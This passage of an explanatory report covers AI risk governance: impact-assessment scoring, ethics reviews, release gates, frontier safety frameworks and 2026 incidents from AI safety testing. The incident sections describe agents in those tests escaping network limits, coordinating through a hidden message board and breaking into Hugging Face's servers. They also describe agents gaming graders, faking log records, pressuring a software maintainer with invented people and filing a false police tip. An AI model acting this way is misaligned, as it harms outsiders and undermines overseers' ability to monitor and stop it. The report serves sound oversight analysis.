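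Suppose the benefits chatbot scores 90 for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. With 61 points, the department would get no reduction, the same as if it had no safeguards. A project with the maximum risk score can only fall to 85%, so it stays at Level IV regardless of its safeguards.

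The level determines what the department must do next, including the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps manage benefit claims show a risk score of 30 and an impact level of I, with no peer review or public notice required.

Departments have to publish their final assessments, but a private company can keep its completed Microsoft form private. The World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how automated systems affect his clients' cases.

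However, the number can seem more precise than it is. Questions about the effects on people's rights, health and income belong to a group worth at most 52 points, while questions about data are worth up to 55. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns little credit, but it also means a department that knows less about its system can get a lower risk score.

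### How well people foresee consequences

Both methods depend on whether the people answering can imagine what might go wrong. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions, nine of whom had released a system to the public. Most considered unintended consequences important but rarely tried to anticipate them. They had no formal method for doing so, and academia rewarded fast publication. The sample is small and academic, but product teams with launch dates may well face similar pressure.

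In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning.

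Authors also used more positive language than negative, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". But some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), a close reading of a sample of statements, found discussion of bias, the environment, labour and privacy, as well as ideas for reducing harm.

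These figures measure effort and tone, not whether the authors' predictions were right. They also come from the first year of a requirement that came with little guidance. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility.

Better tools can help people think of more harms. *Farsight* (2024) tested software that shows developers reports of past AI incidents resembling their project and suggests who might get hurt. The 42 participants, recruited through Google, first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then practised on a different product with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a published list of harms. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summariser without help.

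On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more, and those who had used the written guide named 0.1 fewer. The researchers' raters judged the harms no more likely or severe than before. The second test came in the same session as the practice, so the study does not show a lasting effect. Each group also had only 14 people.

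The ratings were a bigger problem. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated 989 harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The raters were not experts in the products' fields or people whom the products might harm, and either group might have agreed more. But if specialists can barely agree on how serious a harm is, a company should not treat one manager's severity rating as a reliable measurement.

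*RiskLens* (2026) describes several similar tools, including one that collects undesirable consequences of past technologies from online articles. These tools may look better in studies than they would in ordinary companies because, as *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out, motivated people are more likely to volunteer for such studies. Teams, rather than individuals, usually complete impact reviews, but *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) surveyed the available AI tools and found none that had been evaluated against people brainstorming together without AI.

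### Paperwork and changed designs

Critics say that impact reviews mostly produce documents. Good evidence comes from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were withdrawn or rejected and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17%.

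Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The study may understate the effect of the flags, since it could not count authors who abandoned a project because of one. The researchers also interviewed only three authors. But they compared versions of the papers, which provides stronger evidence than asking people whether a review influenced them.

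Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applies pressure earlier, because researchers must complete it before they receive money from one of the university's main AI funding programmes (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Applicants describe the risks to society and say how they will change the design to reduce them. A panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and sociology responds, and can ask for further changes.

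In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones for more work. One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing the tutor with diverse groups of students.

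Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. The researchers warned that oppressive employers could use it to spy on staff, but they promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which specific design features would address the risk. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy features in every paper they published. This might influence other scientists, but it would not stop an employer from spying on staff.

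In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein, a computer scientist, had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. But the survey had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review, so they may have cared about ethics already.

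By late 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. One team planned to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that someone could use the same algorithm to design poisons. It consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help.

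The 17% at ICLR and the 58% at Stanford are not comparable, because the first comes from inspecting papers and the second from asking researchers. But the difference in timing between the two reviews probably matters. ICLR's reviewers raise concerns after the experiments are finished and lose their influence once they reject a paper. Stanford's panel intervenes while the design is still easy to change and the researchers are waiting for money. Ordinary grant applications lack this kind of pressure. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that applicants have little reason to mention harms when funders' criteria emphasise public benefit.

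Neither review gave much of a role to the people the technology might hurt. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members from their process an obvious limitation. Microsoft's sign-off table lists engineers, designers and data scientists as examples of the expertise a team should draw on. A parent or an emergency nurse might spot problems with the health chatbot that they would miss. *ECHO* (2025) similarly argues that anticipating harm requires attention to the field of use and the different roles of the people involved.

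### Borrowing from human-rights due diligence

Companies in other industries already have procedures for finding out whether their business harms people. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting human-rights due diligence, which the United Nations set out in its guiding principles for business. It suggests judging the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is, and whether the company can put it right.

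In the chatbot company's case, longer waits in emergency departments might affect thousands of people, but most would recover the lost time. Bad advice about a baby might affect very few families, but it could cause a death, which cannot be undone. The criteria help explain why the rarer harm deserves urgent attention. Under the UN principles, the company also could not excuse that harm by citing its good advice to everyone else.

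Allison-Hope and colleagues want companies to keep and update a register of important risks, rather than rely on one assessment that soon goes out of date. They also recommend complaint procedures, remedies for people who are harmed, and engagement with those most at risk, especially outside the United States and Europe. Such engagement takes money and skill. They warn that closely regulated consultation can become another compliance exercise, in which people speak less freely because they know others will scrutinise the record.

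The proposal draws on its authors' professional experience, mostly at Google, and includes no test of whether the methods reduce harm. Clearer criteria also do not guarantee that raters will agree. But the recommendations address several weaknesses of existing forms, including their poor treatment of severity and the distance between assessors and the people affected.

Allison-Hope and colleagues also say that a review must allow for "getting to no", where a company completely rethinks a product or decides not to launch it. In its first year, Stanford's panel could recommend against funding a project, but it eventually supported all 41.

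## Making review part of production: who can stop a release

A company acts on a red-team report or an impact review at its release gates. Each gate needs evidence, someone to judge that evidence, and a way to reverse the decision if it proves wrong.

### From planning to withdrawal

The company that sells the homework tutor might set up its gates like this:

| Stage | Evidence | Who decides | Possible decisions | How to reverse it |
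|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Draft impact review, testing budget | Product executive, after hearing from risk staff | Fund, redesign or drop | Cancel the project |
| Training | Security checks, interim tests of the model's abilities | Heads of research and safety | Continue, pause or change the run | Return to an earlier saved copy |
| Testing | Red-team report, updated impact review | Head of safety | Allow a trial, repair and retest, or stop | Reopen testing |
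| Limited release | Complaints, logs and teachers' reports from ten schools | Head of safety and product executive | Widen, extend or end the trial | Withdraw the tutor from ten schools |
| General release | Trial results, system card, rehearsal of a withdrawal | Release committee | Release, remove features, delay or refuse | Restore the previous version |
| Monitoring | Failure rates, incidents, new attacks | Manager on duty, then the committee | Continue, restrict or withdraw | Restore service after retesting |

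The early gates are often weak. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 159 studies and reported that development teams either leave out responsible-AI requirements or state them as high-level goals. They recommend measurable requirements. For the tutor, "safe for children" is too vague to test, so the requirement could instead be that it refers pupils to a trusted adult in at least 99% of conversations about self-harm.

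A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection during research, automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

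At the testing stage, someone has to decide which versions of a model need a full assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls for a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first outside release. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if meaningful new abilities could undermine the original case for release. This saves time, but whoever decides what counts as "meaningful" can exempt a version from the assessment. Google may also skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

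A limited release is a useful check only if the company decides beforehand which results would end it. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured whether users liked the model, and they did. The tutor company could agree to stop its trial if the tutor helps even one pupil hide an eating disorder, however high the satisfaction scores are.

Only a company that still controls its model can reverse its decision after general release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, so its decision to release them is effectively final. Google allows such a release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

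Monitoring also works better when staff know which assumptions to watch. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records its justification for accepting a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The tutor company might record that it accepted a weak filter because only teachers could upload files. If an engineer later let pupils upload files too, the company would know to review the decision.

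### How safety frameworks work as gates

A safety framework applies this method to a few extreme dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

The table compares three developers' rules. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and Google's from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April. OpenAI's come from both the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's own thresholds, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements.

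| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, AI self-improvement |
| Effect of reaching a threshold | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards, stronger security and a written safety case | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
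| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Board's part | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve some risk reports | Governance section gives it no stated role | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a release |

The three companies would respond fairly similarly to a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic would keep its existing protections, including classifiers (separate models that scan questions and answers for danger), access controls and continued red teaming. OpenAI would rate the model High and require safeguards against misuse before release. Google would add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its governance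 function would have to accept the safety case before public release.

The companies differ more in how they treat unreleased models. For misuse risks, Google requires approval of safeguards only before outside release, not before internal use or further training. When a model could accelerate AI research or evade human control, Google also requires approval for high-risk internal uses. OpenAI's 2025 text calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

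Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The current policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

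Who makes the release decision matters because tests rarely settle it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out such a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by publishing an additional report on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI says that when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it sometimes treated the model as having done so, which leads to stronger safeguards.

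Another disputed judgement concerns "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what rival models already pose. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, Google may count that as evidence that its own release adds little danger. The argument can be correct for a single release, but two companies could each cite the other to justify weak safeguards. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, to approve a risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform both bodies.

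Google's text is the vaguest about who is responsible. Its governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and an escalation route, but names no person or committee. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber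 Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Pausing a major run is expensive, so the pause is better evidence of commitment than a promise. But it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, because the Hugging Face incident had already put OpenAI under pressure. The 2025 text also didn't specify the Critical safeguards, and OpenAI was still rewriting that text as Astra approached the threshold.

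### A responsible-AI office in a large company

Safety frameworks do not cover most of the harms that an ordinary product can cause. A recruitment tool may treat applicants unfairly without coming near a threshold for biological weapons. Microsoft has had an Office of Responsible AI since 2019 to deal with this wider range of problems. The office sets company-wide rules, and product teams complete the impact assessment described earlier.

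Microsoft could not send every new feature to a committee, so product teams report only those that meet certain triggers to central staff. A team building software that suggests email subject lines would normally finish its assessment and have its own reviewers check it. A tool that ranks job applicants would meet the trigger for effects on life opportunities, so its team would have to report it as a sensitive use. The system depends on product teams recognising when a feature meets a trigger and reporting it.

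Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions to the sensitive-use programme since 2019, including nearly 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. These figures measure the office's workload, but not how many products it changed or stopped. A more informative example is Microsoft's 2022 announcement that it would withdraw facial-analysis features that inferred people's emotions, although customers were already using them. Microsoft made the announcement while bringing its facial-analysis service into line with its responsible-AI standard.

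Lu and colleagues describe further measures, such as internal audits covering a system's whole life and reports on near misses. Managers may earn more by launching on time than by waiting for a review. A central office cannot solve this problem alone, but companies could address it by writing responsible AI into the chief executive's contract and performance reviews.

### What practitioners say gets in their way

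Interviews suggest that many people who do this work have had little formal power. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many described a reactive process, in which their companies acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. They also lacked suitable measures of success, which made it hard for responsible-AI work to compete with revenue or user growth.

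Ali, Christin and colleagues found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). The companies organised work around product launches, and staff struggled to make ethics a priority. Managers rewarded measurable results, but prevented harms were hard to measure. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get a hearing, and frequent reorganisations broke those relationships. Raising a concern could therefore put a person's career at risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

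Both studies appeared before the first safety frameworks, so they may not describe frontier developers today. They also rely on what practitioners remembered and chose to tell researchers, and cannot show how often a company launched a product despite an objection. But they help explain why a written procedure may have little effect. If the tutor's reviewer needs a favour from the product manager to get a meeting, the reviewer may object only in the worst cases.

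Reorganisation still causes conflict. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that these subjects were divided among senior staff in existing teams. The division could bring specialists closer to the engineers whose work they assess, but it could also leave fewer people responsible for noticing how one risk affects another.

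### Automating the review

Automation could make reviews quicker and more consistent, and leave people more time for difficult cases. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve many of these changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would check that it had met them.

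Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for new and complex issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product teams, which the company judged on how fast they launched products, would now assess their own risks.

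Meta's reply is reasonable if the system sorts cases correctly. But whether a person reviews a product team's work depends partly on the team's own answers, and the team may not recognise a risk that calls for human review. If a company makes 10,000 changes a year, approves 9,000 of them automatically, and the system has wrongly treated 1% of those as low-risk, 90 risky changes reach the public without human review.

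The company could estimate this error rate by having people recheck a random sample of automatic approvals. Even if they found no mistakes in 300, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for red-team tests would give an upper bound of 1%, which is the same 90 changes. A much larger sample would lower the bound but use up some of the time that automation saved.

### What separates a gate from advice

A reviewer without the power to stop a release can still improve a product if managers listen. But a review that is meant to stop releases must also work when managers don't want to listen, so the company needs a written criterion for when a release must stop. It is difficult to decide how detailed that criterion should be. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking. Anthropic has largely moved away from listing the controls that future models will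 need, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This suits a fast-changing technology, but an outsider can more easily show that a company missed a listed control than that its argument was weak.

Precise rules are valuable because nobody can identify a delay without a stated deadline. In 2024 Anthropic reported, after reviewing its own compliance, that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

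Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, because it had found that teams on the shorter one tested often rather than thoroughly. Reviewers need enough time to do the work and repeat it after a repair, and they have to deliver their findings before the decision. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review of a risk report, it gives the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. In most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board finishes its own.

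The decision-maker should also be able to refuse a release without losing money or a promotion. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with an officer responsible for the safety policy, but runs the business releasing the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the company's board committee is a stronger check because it can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments.

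OpenAI's board also has some legal backing. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements the company reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured require directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This helps only if the directors hear about a problem in time. Anthropic gives its staff several ways to report a possible breach of its policy, including one that reaches a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

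Finally, a company should keep a record of refusals. OpenAI's written justifications and Anthropic's risk reports mainly explain why going ahead was acceptable. A fuller record would also show what reviewers blocked, delayed or sent back for changes, what evidence they had, and whether anyone overruled them. Projects sent back for changes should be included because a good review process may rarely reject a project outright. Stanford's ethics panel, for example, refused no proposals in its first year but sent some back for more work.

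## When safety testing causes harm: the incidents of 2026

Release gates control when a product reaches customers, but a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The risk was small when testers typed questions into a chatbot and read the answers, but it is larger with AI agents, which run programs, browse websites and fill in forms. If the homework tutor could send emails, a careless test of that feature might email an actual head teacher.

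Cybersecurity tests are especially hazardous. To learn whether an agent can break into a computer system, testers have to give it a computer, software tools and a target. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep its actions from affecting anything else. But the agent may need to download software, which requires some connection outside the sandbox. Testers also tend to switch off the filters that block dangerous activity, so that they measure the model alone. These choices make the test more informative but also more dangerous. Testers also have to decide how strong the sandbox should be before they know what the model can do.

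### OpenAI's missed warnings and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a September 29 New York Times article, reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security protocols in response.

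OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and its accompanying technical report, both from August 26, 2026, trace the agents' behaviour back to that spring. On May 8, during a training run, an agent needed files to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get around the block and failed. On May 12, another agent that was missing a file used an internal service for installing software to leave a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both this and the message board.

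On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Responders saw that the agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service, which failed on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. But one of the company's teams had seen the board in May, and responders had seen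 it again in June.

Agents built a new message board on July 8 and regained internet access. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board during this period, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

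The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and assumed that the grader would also check how they got each flag. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR later concluded that the models' main aim seemed to be to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the activity in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical".

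According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alert drew attention to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

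### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It conceded in the technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also described the breach as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents influencing one another. According to an AI-generated summary of the Times article, published with The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the company replied that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

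By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that caused most of the damage. During the pause in reinforcement learning, the company moved staff to security and safety work. Some work then resumed with tighter restrictions on network access. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be broken.

Two new rules deal with the missed warnings. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, during reinforcement learning or testing that involves tools. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Now, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

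Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the review's scope and could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR said that, except where noted, no removal affected its main conclusions. The review did not cover the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI and the Times.

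### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month, although no agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access, to reproduce the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Both were common practice in such tests.

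In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

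The actions took place between July 25 and 28. On July 28, a general security monitor, which AISI had not designed for watching tests, detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had gone unnoticed for up to three days. They published their report on August 4.

AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Others misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters.

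Clearer instructions might not have been enough to prevent harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

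### What other companies found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported on July 31 that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet. In all three, Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no connection.

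The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August while collecting records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal.

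Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through an online form, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page described nobody. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Police nonetheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably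 catches such behaviour.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. The article mentions no similar disclosure by Google, which could mean that Google had no such incident, had not found one, or had not announced it.

### Five failures and the precautions against them

These incidents involved several different failures. Monitoring here means watching a test while it runs, and detection means finding out afterwards what happened.

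| Failure | Example | Ordinary precaution | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Anthropic's outside firm left tests connected to the internet | Check the connection before every test | Unknown flaws in software the agents can reach |
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests | Watch every risky test and block forbidden actions | Actions that leave misleading records |
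| Escalation | OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert | Name who must hear of a warning and who must stop the test | A warning that nobody recognises as serious |
| Detection | Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January | List every test with internet access and review its records promptly | Errors in automated searches of very large archives |
| Disclosure | Philadelphia police waited about two months | Set a deadline for telling the people affected | Incidents that nobody has detected |

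Isolation failed for different reasons. A simple connection check would probably have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so available security updates would not have stopped them, but a second, independent barrier might have. OpenAI is now adding more such barriers. AISI's sandbox held, but the institute had chosen to connect it to the internet.

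OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. METR also found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. The faking was small in scale, but it shows that reading the records is an imperfect safeguard.

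Better instructions and filters would also have reduced the danger. In experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software used in the company's products could reduce its tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By a crude calculation, a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the rest.

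The failure to escalate is the hardest to excuse, because stopping the test in June required no new technology, only someone with the authority and willingness to do it. The employees' emails suggest that this may have been difficult because executives had already put the release schedule ahead of a similar concern. The emails do not show that the schedule influenced the on-call staff's decision on June 27.

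Anthropic has since added a tool that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The tool combines isolation, monitoring and escalation, so the company depends less on a tired employee recognising a new kind of problem at night.

### Whether voluntary practice failed

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that OpenAI's voluntary practices failed to prevent harm. The company already had monitors but chose not to run them on some of its most dangerous tests. Its staff raised concerns, and its security tools raised alerts. Each time, people inside the company decided to continue. The White House accord and the Times article came afterwards.

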